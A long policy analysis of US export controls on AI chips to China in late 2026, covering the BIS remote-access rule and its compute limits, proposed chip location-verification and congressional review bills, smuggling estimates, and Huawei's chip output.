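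Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore keep filling its data centers in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a license. The exemption makes sense if American owners are easier to investigate and punish, but being based in the United States is weak evidence that a company is honest. Hao Global, which pleaded guilty in the Gatekeeper case, was a Houston company, and the alleged front in the Florida case was also American. A similar company with a subsidiary in Malaysia might qualify for the exemption until someone checked its reports.

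BIS also warned foreign governments that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it might respond by restricting their exports to the United States or lowering their status under the export rules. The warning gives governments that had treated chip diversion as an American problem a trade reason to police it.

### From selling chips to renting them

Until November, BIS had generally treated computing power as a service outside its rules. It concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. Export law covers goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a server receives none of them. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the controls therefore did not stop data centers from serving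 customers in places where exporting the chips would have required a license.

Under the new rule, BIS still does not require a license for the rental itself. But it does require one to export, reexport or transfer chips when the supplier knows that they will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so a supplier that avoids asking can still violate the rule.

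That would leave a gap if a data center bought its chips for local customers and signed a Chinese customer a year later. BIS closes the gap in its regulations by counting a change in a chip's end use as a transfer within the country, even if the chip never moves. The data center's owner would then need a license, although it had exported nothing.

The rule applies only to an export, reexport or foreign transfer, so it appears not to cover data centers inside the United States. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia is probably unaffected. The House of Representatives had passed a broader measure, the Remote Access Security Act, on January 12, 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The law firm adds that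 many people saw a gap in BIS's existing powers. If a court agreed with them, BIS would have to defend the rule as a control on chips rather than on computing.

The size of a permitted rental depends on total processing performance, or TPP. The limit is 12 million TPP, and an H100 has about 15,824:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The limit is 333 chips for Blackwell B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, and about 2,400 for old A100s. Smugglers charged roughly $50,000 per chip in 2024, server included, so 758 H100s would cost about $38 million at that price.

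A cluster of that size is small for a leading AI laboratory but still useful. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours, using 2,048 chips for a little under two months. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so a Chinese company that rented 758 such chips could do the same amount of computing in about five months. The rule would slow a company trying to match the best models of late 2026, which need far more computing, but would not stop one from repeating the work that alarmed Washington in January 2025. The limit is also far above most of the PLA's known requests. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s in 2025 could rent them and stay well within the limit, though other controls on military users might still apply.

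BIS is less clear about whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them combined. If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data center, together they use 1,000 chips, well over the limit, but none exceeds it alone. BIS refers to access for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers, and lists the counting method among the issues the industry should comment on.

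The rule adds up the computing power in linked data centers, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. This should prevent an operator from staying under the limit by dividing a training cluster between two buildings. It may do less to restrict customers who only run finished models. A chatbot can answer one user from a server in Johor and another from a server in Bangkok without the two servers communicating. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would have 7,000 chips for running models, possibly without any operator exceeding the limit.

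BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show, because it considers them harmless enough not to need a license. But these systems run on the same chips as language models, and a company can use those chips to train a language model at night, when fewer people are watching videos. The exemption therefore requires a data center to know what its customer is computing. This is harder to check than the customer's identity, and in 2022 BIS doubted that sellers could reliably establish even the identity.

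License applications for data centers that exceed the limit get case-by-case review rather than a presumption of denial. Centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that don't obtain one face restrictions on future supplies. Many existing rentals may therefore continue for some time, and some could become permanent.

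The legality of those earlier rentals is disputed, though Wiley Rein's reading of the 2009 and 2014 opinions favors the data centers. If the rentals were lawful, a company that rented thousands of chips to Chinese customers in 2025 is not liable for doing so unless it broke another rule. Morrison Foerster also explains that BIS has removed a common defense for foreign-made equipment. A foreign product with only a small share of controlled American parts normally falls outside the rules, but here a single controlled chip brings a foreign server under them.

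The rule also tightens controls on chip factories, which already had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted data-center chip unless they could show otherwise. BIS removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Without this change, a Chinese designer might have opened an office in a third country and ordered its own AI chips from a Taiwanese plant, with no need to smuggle Nvidia's.

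### How the affected countries responded

The rule took effect without the usual prior public comment period. BIS relied on the 2018 export control law to skip that step (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies and governments can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule began to apply.

Singapore's government reacted cautiously, saying it was "studying the details," according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). Garekar wrote that the crackdown could end the region's data-center boom. Singapore had reasons not to object strongly, since it was prosecuting people over diverted servers and its own Megaspeed inquiry was still open.

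Malaysia had acted earlier, in July 2025, when it began requiring a permit to export or transship high-performance American AI chips. On November 12, 2026, four days before BIS released its rule, the Malaysian government said it was considering a law to supervise data centers and their use of advanced chips, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). A Malaysian law could be more effective than an American one in some respects, because local inspectors can enter a building without another government's permission.

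The main worry in the region is lost business. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, told Bloomberg that American restrictions would weaken demand for AI computing in existing and planned data centers. He expected Malaysia to suffer most, but thought Thailand and Indonesia would be affected too. The drop in demand depends on how many of the region's customers are Chinese and how many licenses BIS grants, and neither figure is public. American cloud companies may take over some of the business, because the exemption lets them import chips more easily.

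The rule may also lead these countries to buy more Chinese equipment. On December 9, the Swedish news site Techkoll reported in a headline that Malaysia was building two separate national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese. Such plans usually take longer than three weeks, so the rule probably did not cause them. They suggest that Malaysia had already been preparing for the possibility that it might not be able to rely on American chips alone.

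### The Chip Security Act

None of this helps officials find a chip after a licensed buyer has moved it. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to address that problem, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version the same month. The original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that controlled chips be equipped with location verification before export. Exporters would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, was in the hands of an unauthorized user, or had been tampered with.

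The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, which allowed it to move forward but did not mean that Congress had passed it.

The bill's central term, "chip security mechanism," covers methods that fail in different ways, such as a visit by an auditor and a signal from the chip.

An auditor visits a data center and checks the machines against a list. This works even on old equipment and needs no new technology, but a visit is expensive. To catch replica servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case, an auditor could turn the machines on and make them perform a calculation that only the real chips could complete quickly. Either check covers only the day of the visit, and the owner could send the servers abroad the following week.

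An attestation can come from a person or a machine. A customer may sign a declaration that its chips are still in Kuala Lumpur, but this takes almost no effort and deters mainly those who fear prosecution. A chip can provide stronger evidence if the manufacturer has stored a secret digital key inside it. An outside server sends the chip a new random number, and the chip uses its key to sign it. Because the number changes each time, nobody can replay an old answer. The signature shows that a particular chip has replied, but not where the chip is.

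To learn where the chip is, the server also measures how long the reply takes.

### What a 10-millisecond reply shows

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. A message has to reach the chip and come back, so half of the total time gives the longest possible one-way trip:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

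If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the server (200 × 10 ÷ 2). It is usually much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay.

A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer, because the reply cannot travel faster than light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fiber. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in Shenzhen. Forwarding the question through a computer in Malaysia does not help, because only the chip has the key needed to answer, so the message still has to travel to China and back.

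The same test is weaker elsewhere. The southern tip of China's Yunnan province is a little over 800 kilometers from Bangkok, so a 10-millisecond reply to a Bangkok server would not rule out China. Ruling it out would require a reply within about 8 milliseconds, or a second server closer to the data center. Using several servers can narrow the area further, since the chip must be within the maximum distance implied by each reply time.

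Radio signals and the laser links between satellites are also faster than signals in fiber. They travel at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, which extends the 10-millisecond circle to 1,500 kilometers. A cautious inspector would use this larger radius, which is still small enough to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Shenzhen. Distinguishing a chip in Thailand from one in China would require even faster replies.

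Kohls and Diaz, two computer scientists, tested this kind of timing in 2022 with a system called VerLoc, which measured the delays between computers in a privacy network. The median error was 60 kilometers, more than accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, and in simulations the system coped with up to 20% of the computers cheating. But the real-world test used ordinary internet servers, and it did not involve smugglers who had physical possession of the hardware and were trying to defeat the system. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Google already tracked its own AI chips in its data centers, but that is easier than a government's task of locating other people's chips that may be hidden.

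A determined smuggler has two main ways to defeat the test. The first is to extract the secret key and put it in a computer in Malaysia, which can then answer for a chip in China. This requires skilled work on the hardware, possibly chip by chip if each has its own key, so it should deter a trader with a few hundred servers more than a state laboratory that needs sixteen. The second is to disconnect the chip. A server can simulate a missile without a network connection, and most of the calculations in the PLA's tenders could run offline.

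Officials would then treat a chip going offline as a warning sign, but legally held chips also go offline. Suppose exporters have sold a million chips with location checks, and smugglers have taken 10,000 of them and disconnected them all. If just 2% of the other 990,000 are offline because of repairs, storage or network faults, officials will have 29,800 offline chips to investigate, about two-thirds of which were not smuggled. That list would still be much better than a random sample, where only 1% of the chips would be smuggled. Investigators could narrow it by looking for whole orders that went offline at once, or by asking owners to reconnect their chips by a certain date.

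The system would also reduce BIS's dependence on sellers' records, which were reportedly 50,000 chips short in the Megaspeed investigation. If each chip had its own identity and officials had a list of every chip the manufacturer made, they could look for missing chips without first tracing each sale. But a location check would not show who was renting the chips, so a server in Malaysia rented entirely to a Chinese laboratory would pass.

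The US government has already used a simpler form of tracking. Reuters reported in August 2025 that officials had hidden tracking devices in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers. These devices can help build a case against a suspected network, but smugglers can search for them and throw them away.

### Nvidia's objections and its own software

Nvidia opposed mandatory tracking technology in 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August post that chips should contain no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers and hostile governments could find them too. He rejected comparisons with phone-finding features, which owners choose to turn on. His main argument concerned disabling chips remotely, which a timing check does not require, and Cotton's bill would have required reports to BIS rather than automatic shutdown. Even so, software that responds to outside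 servers gives attackers another target, and some military and commercial customers have good reasons to keep their systems offline.

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The episode supports the industry's claim that tracking could drive away customers, but China was also encouraging companies to buy domestic chips and may have welcomed a reason to discourage Nvidia purchases. Supporters of the bill can reply that customers outside China have few equally good alternatives, though this will be less true if Huawei or another supplier catches up.

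The industry can also object that the original bill's 180-day deadline was too short, because designing a new chip takes years. But Nvidia's own work suggests that existing chips can support location verification. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the company had built location software that used security features already in its chips and the delay in their communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips. The company described it as a way for data-center operators to monitor the condition and inventory of their equipment, and said that customers would choose whether to install it.

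The company's Fleet Intelligence system appears to have grown out of this work. Because it is voluntary, honest operators may adopt it, but a smuggling network has no reason to. A legal requirement would change that only if refusing to use the system had consequences, such as a reported violation or the loss of future supplies. Huang was probably right to warn senators that some customers might refuse it, and such refusals are why a voluntary version would miss the buyers who most concern BIS.

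### The AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts

The AI OVERWATCH Act would mainly limit the president's power to allow chip exports. Its main provisions would ban sending Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China and create a procedure for Congress to review licenses for other advanced chips. Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in December 2025, soon after President Trump approved H200 sales to China. His committee backed it by a large majority in January 2026.

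BIS already presumes that it will deny Blackwell licenses for China, so the ban would change little at first. It matters because a reversal like Trump's on the H200 would then require a new act of Congress, not just the president's decision.

The review procedure resembles the one for large arms sales. The administration would notify the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee before a license took effect, and Congress would have 30 days to block it with a joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Congress has never blocked an arms sale by joint resolution. The procedure would delay sales and give lawmakers details about the buyers, but it would rarely prevent a sale the president wanted.

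Supporters can argue that publicity is itself valuable, since Nvidia and BIS would have to defend each large license. The administration argues for flexibility, because officials negotiating with China may want to offer a chip license quickly, or withdraw one. The Act would treat chip sales more like weapons sales than ordinary trade, going further than BIS's January 2026 rule in treating chips as a national security matter.

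The MATCH Act aims to bring allied countries' restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China into line with American ones. The most important foreign supplier is ASML of the Netherlands, and the bill remained a source of tension even as the Dutch joined an American-led chip alliance, according to *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* (Martindale, 2026). The bill has little to do with smuggling, but the case for controlling AI chips depends partly on controlling the equipment, because limits on Nvidia's sales matter less if China can make enough comparable chips itself.

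The measures would apply quite differently to the same customer, as these examples show. The columns for the two acts describe earlier versions, and the December 2026 texts may differ.

| Situation | November 2026 rule | Chip Security Act | AI OVERWATCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys H100s, then ships them to Shenzhen | License needed before the chips reach Malaysia | Could reveal the move, or the chips' silence | No effect |
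| A Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model | License needed | No effect | No effect |
| A Chinese company rents 500 H100s there, and the data center has no other Chinese customers | Below the limit | No effect | No effect |
| Nvidia seeks a license to sell H200s to a company in China | No change | Could check the chips' location after delivery | 30-day review by Congress |
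| Nvidia seeks a license to sell Blackwell chips to a company in China | No change | No effect on the license | Sale banned |

### The defense bill in December 2026

Congress often passes smaller measures by attaching them to the annual defense bill, which it almost always approves. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the 2027 bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Negotiators then had to agree on a single text.

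On December 8, the U.S. House of Representatives published the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which reportedly contains all three chip bills. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg, describes it as the negotiated version. The House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, was due to take it up on December 9, with final votes in both chambers to follow. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) says Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, with support from both parties.

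As of December 9, the three measures were still proposals. The president would also have to sign the bill, though a bill that contains the military's budget authority is harder to refuse. BIS would then need time to write rules for location checks, so exporters would not face the new requirements immediately.

### How much did the Megaspeed affair change?

Most of the ideas in the new restrictions were much older than the scandal, but the timing can make the restrictions look like a response to Huang's resignation. BIS released its rule less than a week after the resignation, and negotiators published the defense bill five days after Huang testified about Megaspeed.

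BIS had been hearing warnings about rented computing power since the October 2022 rule. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act ten months before the affair reached its height. By August 31, 2026, the administration was already considering limits on China's remote use of chips, according to *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called the plan a cut-down version of the AI Diffusion Rule and said officials might share it with the industry in September. That description suggests officials were considering licenses for particular countries as well as limits on renting.

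The scandal probably affected the timing. In mid-November, the Commerce Department was finishing the remote access rule, which could help it answer its critics, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. Trump was also about to travel to Asia and meet Xi Jinping, which gave officials another reason to act that week, or perhaps to wait.

It may also have changed who was in charge. BIS normally writes export rules, but its press release said this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Two days before the date on the press release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed Commerce for the delay over Megaspeed. The wording could mean that Bessent's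 side had won the dispute, or that Commerce wanted others to take responsibility for a rule it disliked.

The bills also predate Huang's resignation. Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act 18 months before Huang resigned, and House committee members had approved both it and the AI OVERWATCH Act by March 2026. The Dutch were already worried about the MATCH Act in June, and by July all three bills were reportedly headed for the defense bill. Megaspeed cannot have inspired them, although the first newspaper investigation of the company, in October 2025, may have won them some supporters.

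Its largest effect was probably to weaken the opposition. A year earlier, negotiators had dropped the GAIN AI Act after Nvidia lobbied against it. On December 3, 2026, Huang apologized to senators, ten days after Nvidia's board had reinstated him as chief executive. Two cabinet departments had just argued in public about who had been too lenient. These events left Nvidia poorly placed to lobby Congress again. The vote on the defense bill will not show how many members changed their minds about chips, because the bill also covers submarines, water projects and forest management.

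## Does military risk justify limits on a whole country?

The three measures in the December 2026 defense bill would add to controls that already cover every buyer in China. People who argue about that breadth often have different goals for the controls. Some want to keep AI chips away from the Chinese military, while others want to limit China's total computing power, whoever uses it. Nvidia says the US is more secure if China keeps relying on American technology. A fact that supports the controls under one of these goals can count against them under another.

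### Telling civilian buyers from military ones

Gregory Allen, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, gives the standard case for countrywide limits in *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. He writes that American companies reliably obeyed the older ban on sales to military users, but that networks of resellers inside China still got the chips to the military. Better screening by American sellers would not have helped, because the chips were resold after reaching China. Allen therefore considered a block on the whole country overdue.

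CSET had found similar purchases in its study of 97 AI chips ordered by the Chinese military, but its conclusion was more cautious. It warned that cracking down on a few military suppliers and embargoing AI chips both had serious limitations and could harm American interests. It preferred controls on high-end chips, which BIS adopted in 2022, and more intelligence gathering from public sources. However, those controls worked much like an embargo on the best chips.

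Allen's argument also needs the premise that the Chinese military gains a lot from AI chips, because use by both the military and civilians doesn't justify a ban on its own. Both also use laptops, steel and electricity, and few people would ban those exports for that reason.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the licensing of H200s, which relies on Chinese buyers' assurances. Officials can reply that an older chip is safe enough to accept some mistakes about who uses it, but that reply depends on how dangerous the chip is, not on whether they can identify its user.

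### The national total

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wants to limit China's total computing power to protect the largest possible American lead, the goal Jake Sullivan set in 2022. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves chips as the one large American advantage. David Feith of the Hudson Institute calls computing power "China's principal chokepoint." American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* proposes the strictest of these limits, a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

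The PLA deploys commercial AI models, and McFaul and Bresnick reason that restrictions that slow the companies training them will also slow the PLA. The number of chips matters too, because a model that finds flaws in an enemy's software is more useful if a thousand copies can search at once, and every copy needs chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, likewise expect a country's economic power to depend partly on how many chips it has to run its AI systems.

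China could respond to limits by pooling the chips it has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that it will build clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the American ones. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two analysts' estimates of the country's total, about 2.7 million H100-equivalents from counting chips and about 2.8 million from counting workloads. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.3.) A cluster of 100,000 H100s would use less than 4% of either total. A national shortage would limit how many Chinese laboratories could compete at the frontier and how many customers they could serve, but it might not keep the best one from competing.

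Pooling chips gets harder as models grow. McGuire reports that the computing power needed for a leading training run has risen about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, if such a run needs 100,000 H100s this year, one of the same length will need 420,000 next year, about 1.8 million in two years and 7.4 million in three. The last figure is well over twice the ChinaTalk estimates. China will add chips in the meantime, but pooling alone would probably keep one laboratory near the frontier for only two or three years.

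Rakesh Kumar (2025), an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argued that advanced chips only make AI cheaper and that China can succeed without them. He is right that many old chips can do the work of one new chip, given enough time and electricity. But a laboratory with a fixed budget can run fewer experiments each year if it uses older chips. More efficient methods help, but they also help American laboratories, which have more chips. Martijn Rasser, a technology policy analyst, told The Cipher Brief that frontier developers need both efficiency and raw computing power.

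### A military program that needs 2,000 chips

Suppose a Chinese military program needs 2,000 AI chips and smugglers bring 20,000 into the country each year. If the program gets first pick, it will have all its chips in about five weeks. Halving the smuggling would only extend that to about ten weeks. To leave the program short after a year, enforcement would have to stop more than 90% of the smuggled chips.

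Suppose Chinese companies would import a million chips a year if the law allowed it, but smuggle in only 20,000 under export controls. Suppose also that Chinese factories make another 500,000 of equal quality. China would gain 1.5 million chips a year without controls and 520,000 with them, or about 65% less.

| Policy goal | Who argues from it | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips from the armed forces | Allen; BIS in much of its 2022 rule | Fails, because the program gets all 2,000 chips |
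| Limit China's total computing power | McGuire and Feith | Mostly succeeds, because the yearly supply falls by 65% |
| Keep China dependent on American technology | Jensen Huang and David Sacks | Fails, because Chinese factories now supply 96% of the chips |

To cancel the effect on the national total, Chinese factories would have to nearly triple their output in response to the controls.

It is generous to assume that the program would get first pick of the smuggled chips. PLA units have often bought chips in small batches from obscure suppliers, and some had to advertise more than once. If the program got only 1% of the smuggled chips, it would receive 200 a year and need ten years to fill its order. But if the government considered the program important enough, it could order a Chinese company to hand over chips it already had, including ones it had bought legally.

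Nvidia cites the small size of known military requests as evidence that its chips matter little to the PLA. But smugglers can easily meet a small need, so the same evidence suggests that it will be hard for export controls to keep the PLA from getting the chips it wants. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang used to say he was certain that China was not using American chips to train its weapons. He offered no such assurance when House members questioned him on December 1, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026).

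A mature program may need far more chips than the tenders suggest. Allen describes Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to adopt AI faster. Its budget eventually passed $250 million a year, and a significant share went to specialized computing. If half of the budget paid for chips at $50,000 each, including servers, one project would buy 2,500 chips a year. A military with several dozen such projects would notice a national shortage.

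### What smuggling shows about the controls

Supporters of stricter enforcement see smuggling as evidence that the controls limit access to chips, since few people would pay extra and risk prison for a chip they could buy legally. By contrast, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a grey market growing faster than the agencies trying to contain it, and predicts that buyers will get around any single point of control.

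The controls can make chips scarce in China even while some are smuggled in, so it matters how many get through. In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated with 90% confidence that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The low end is close to what indictments and press investigations had already documented. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power at the time, and the high end would be most of it.

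This share is much larger than the one in Grunewald and Fist's 2025 study, whose median estimate implied that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024. The two studies cover different periods and use different counting methods, so the gap does not mean that smuggling tripled.

Isabel Juniewicz, who wrote the Epoch estimate, later found support for it in customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. That sixfold difference is large, even though two countries' trade figures seldom match and goods that pass through a third port can distort them.

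Smuggling hardly changes the national total if it brings in 20,000 chips a year, as in the example above, but it matters a great deal if it supplies a third of all Chinese computing power. In that case, a government that wants to limit the total has good reason to spend money on enforcement. The case for enforcement is weaker if the only goal is to deny the PLA a few thousand chips. Enforcement would have to be almost perfect, because even 1% of Epoch's median estimate getting through would amount to 6,600 H100-equivalents.

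The price premium on chips in China might be a better test of the controls than the volume of smuggling. If the controls restrict supply, the same chip should cost more in Shenzhen than in Singapore, and the difference should shrink as smuggled, licensed or Chinese-made chips fill the shortage. BIS could collect these prices cheaply because many traders advertise openly.

### Chinese chip output and the shortage of 2026

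Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 vary by a factor of four. According to McGuire, the Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire doubled the highest figure to 800,000 to test his argument, and Epoch AI later estimated the same number. His argument held up reasonably well, because he calculated that even with 800,000 chips, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia.

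Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the four-year-old H100.

Memory is the main bottleneck. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Chinese companies built up more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. It estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use stockpiled or smuggled memory, half use a slower kind, and only 240,000, or 16%, use Chinese HBM. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in late November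 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and an Ascend chip contains two.) This estimate is compatible with Epoch AI's much lower figure, because Huawei cannot finish a chip without memory. But the SemiAnalysis estimate suggests that Chinese output could rise quickly once the memory makers catch up.

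Epoch AI also considered an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China has 18 times as much HBM manufacturing capacity as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, still fewer than Nvidia makes now. That result could satisfy American officials who want a lead, but not those who want to deny the PLA computing power, since one year's output would be several times China's present total.

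Chinese companies were openly complaining of a shortage by November 2026. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, who said the new limits on remote access could make a future model take longer to develop: "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data center plans. SMIC was running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

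Part of the shortage was Beijing's choice. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the Chinese government had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Those chips would have added about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output. McGuire interprets an earlier Chinese refusal of H20s as a bargaining tactic. The government may also have accepted some scarcity to build up domestic suppliers.

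It is hard to establish how much the controls slowed Chinese AI, because nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have done with unlimited chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the controls made development more costly and uncertain, and that developers adjusted by using permitted chips and more efficient models. Together with the chip shortage, these findings suggest a real but poorly measured delay.

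### Do the controls help Huawei?

Critics warn that the United States is building up its own competitor. Zhang (2026) wrote in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that tighter export controls were accelerating China's drive toward self-sufficiency (*Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Investors seem to agree, since shares of Chinese suppliers surged after the November rule, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026). Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

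Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Zhang's most striking figure is a 613% increase in revenue at the memory maker CXMT, but CXMT's president attributed the increase to greater production and higher prices during a memory shortage.

Epoch AI describes a more specific way the controls could help Huawei. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading labs use it heavily and find bugs, which Nvidia then fixes. Huawei's software is years behind. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. If the controls leave Chinese labs with only Huawei's chips to buy, the labs will have to find and report the bugs in Huawei's software. Fixing those bugs would improve the software and attract more customers.

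Defenders of the controls reply that China had decided to replace American chips long before 2022. FDD (2025) calls self-reliance longstanding Communist Party doctrine, and Allen points to the more than $100 billion in semiconductor subsidies China announced in 2014. He also argues that chip controls work together with limits on chipmaking equipment, which make it hard for Chinese factories to meet the new demand.

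This is a good response to the claim that continued sales would have persuaded Beijing to abandon its plans, but a weaker one to Epoch AI's point about customers. A subsidy that pays for a factory can't easily make Alibaba choose a worse chip when a better one is on sale. The controls did not create Huawei's ambitions, but they probably won it customers sooner.

Huang and Sacks have drawn the opposite lesson and want to sell China enough chips to keep its developers on American technology. Nvidia had a substantial position to defend, with 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to an analyst cited by Kok and colleagues. But dependence gives Washington leverage only if it might cut off the supply, and each interruption encourages buyers to look elsewhere. The Singaporean economist Tan Kong Yam told Kok and colleagues that China had learned not to depend on the goodwill of American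 corporate leaders. Beijing's handling of the 600,000 H200s also suggests that Nvidia cannot keep China dependent just by offering more chips.

The disagreement is partly about time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that export controls have historically had little long-run success in stopping technology from spreading, and finds little evidence that the performance gap will last. Yet it projects that Huawei's production capacity will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027. A temporary lead may be worth the risk of a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s if the next three or four years determine who gains most militarily from AI, but it may not be if the rivalry lasts for decades.

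### Who bears the costs

The November 2026 rule quickly affected companies outside both countries. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia.

Supporters of the rule can reply that much of this business existed because of the earlier controls. Chinese companies rented chips abroad when they could no longer buy them at home, and overseas data centers came to supply roughly 30% of their AI computing power. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the amount they could rent to rise from one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. A data center that prospered by helping customers get around a restriction has a weak complaint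 when Washington extends it, but the complaint is much stronger from a Malaysian company that has no Chinese customers and now needs a license too.

Chip shortages hurt some users in China more than others. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to do best because they invested early in their own data centers. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent computing power from their rivals. University laboratories with small budgets are probably even worse off. If the government also gives military work priority, the PLA could be among the last users affected, even though Washington cited the PLA to justify the limits.

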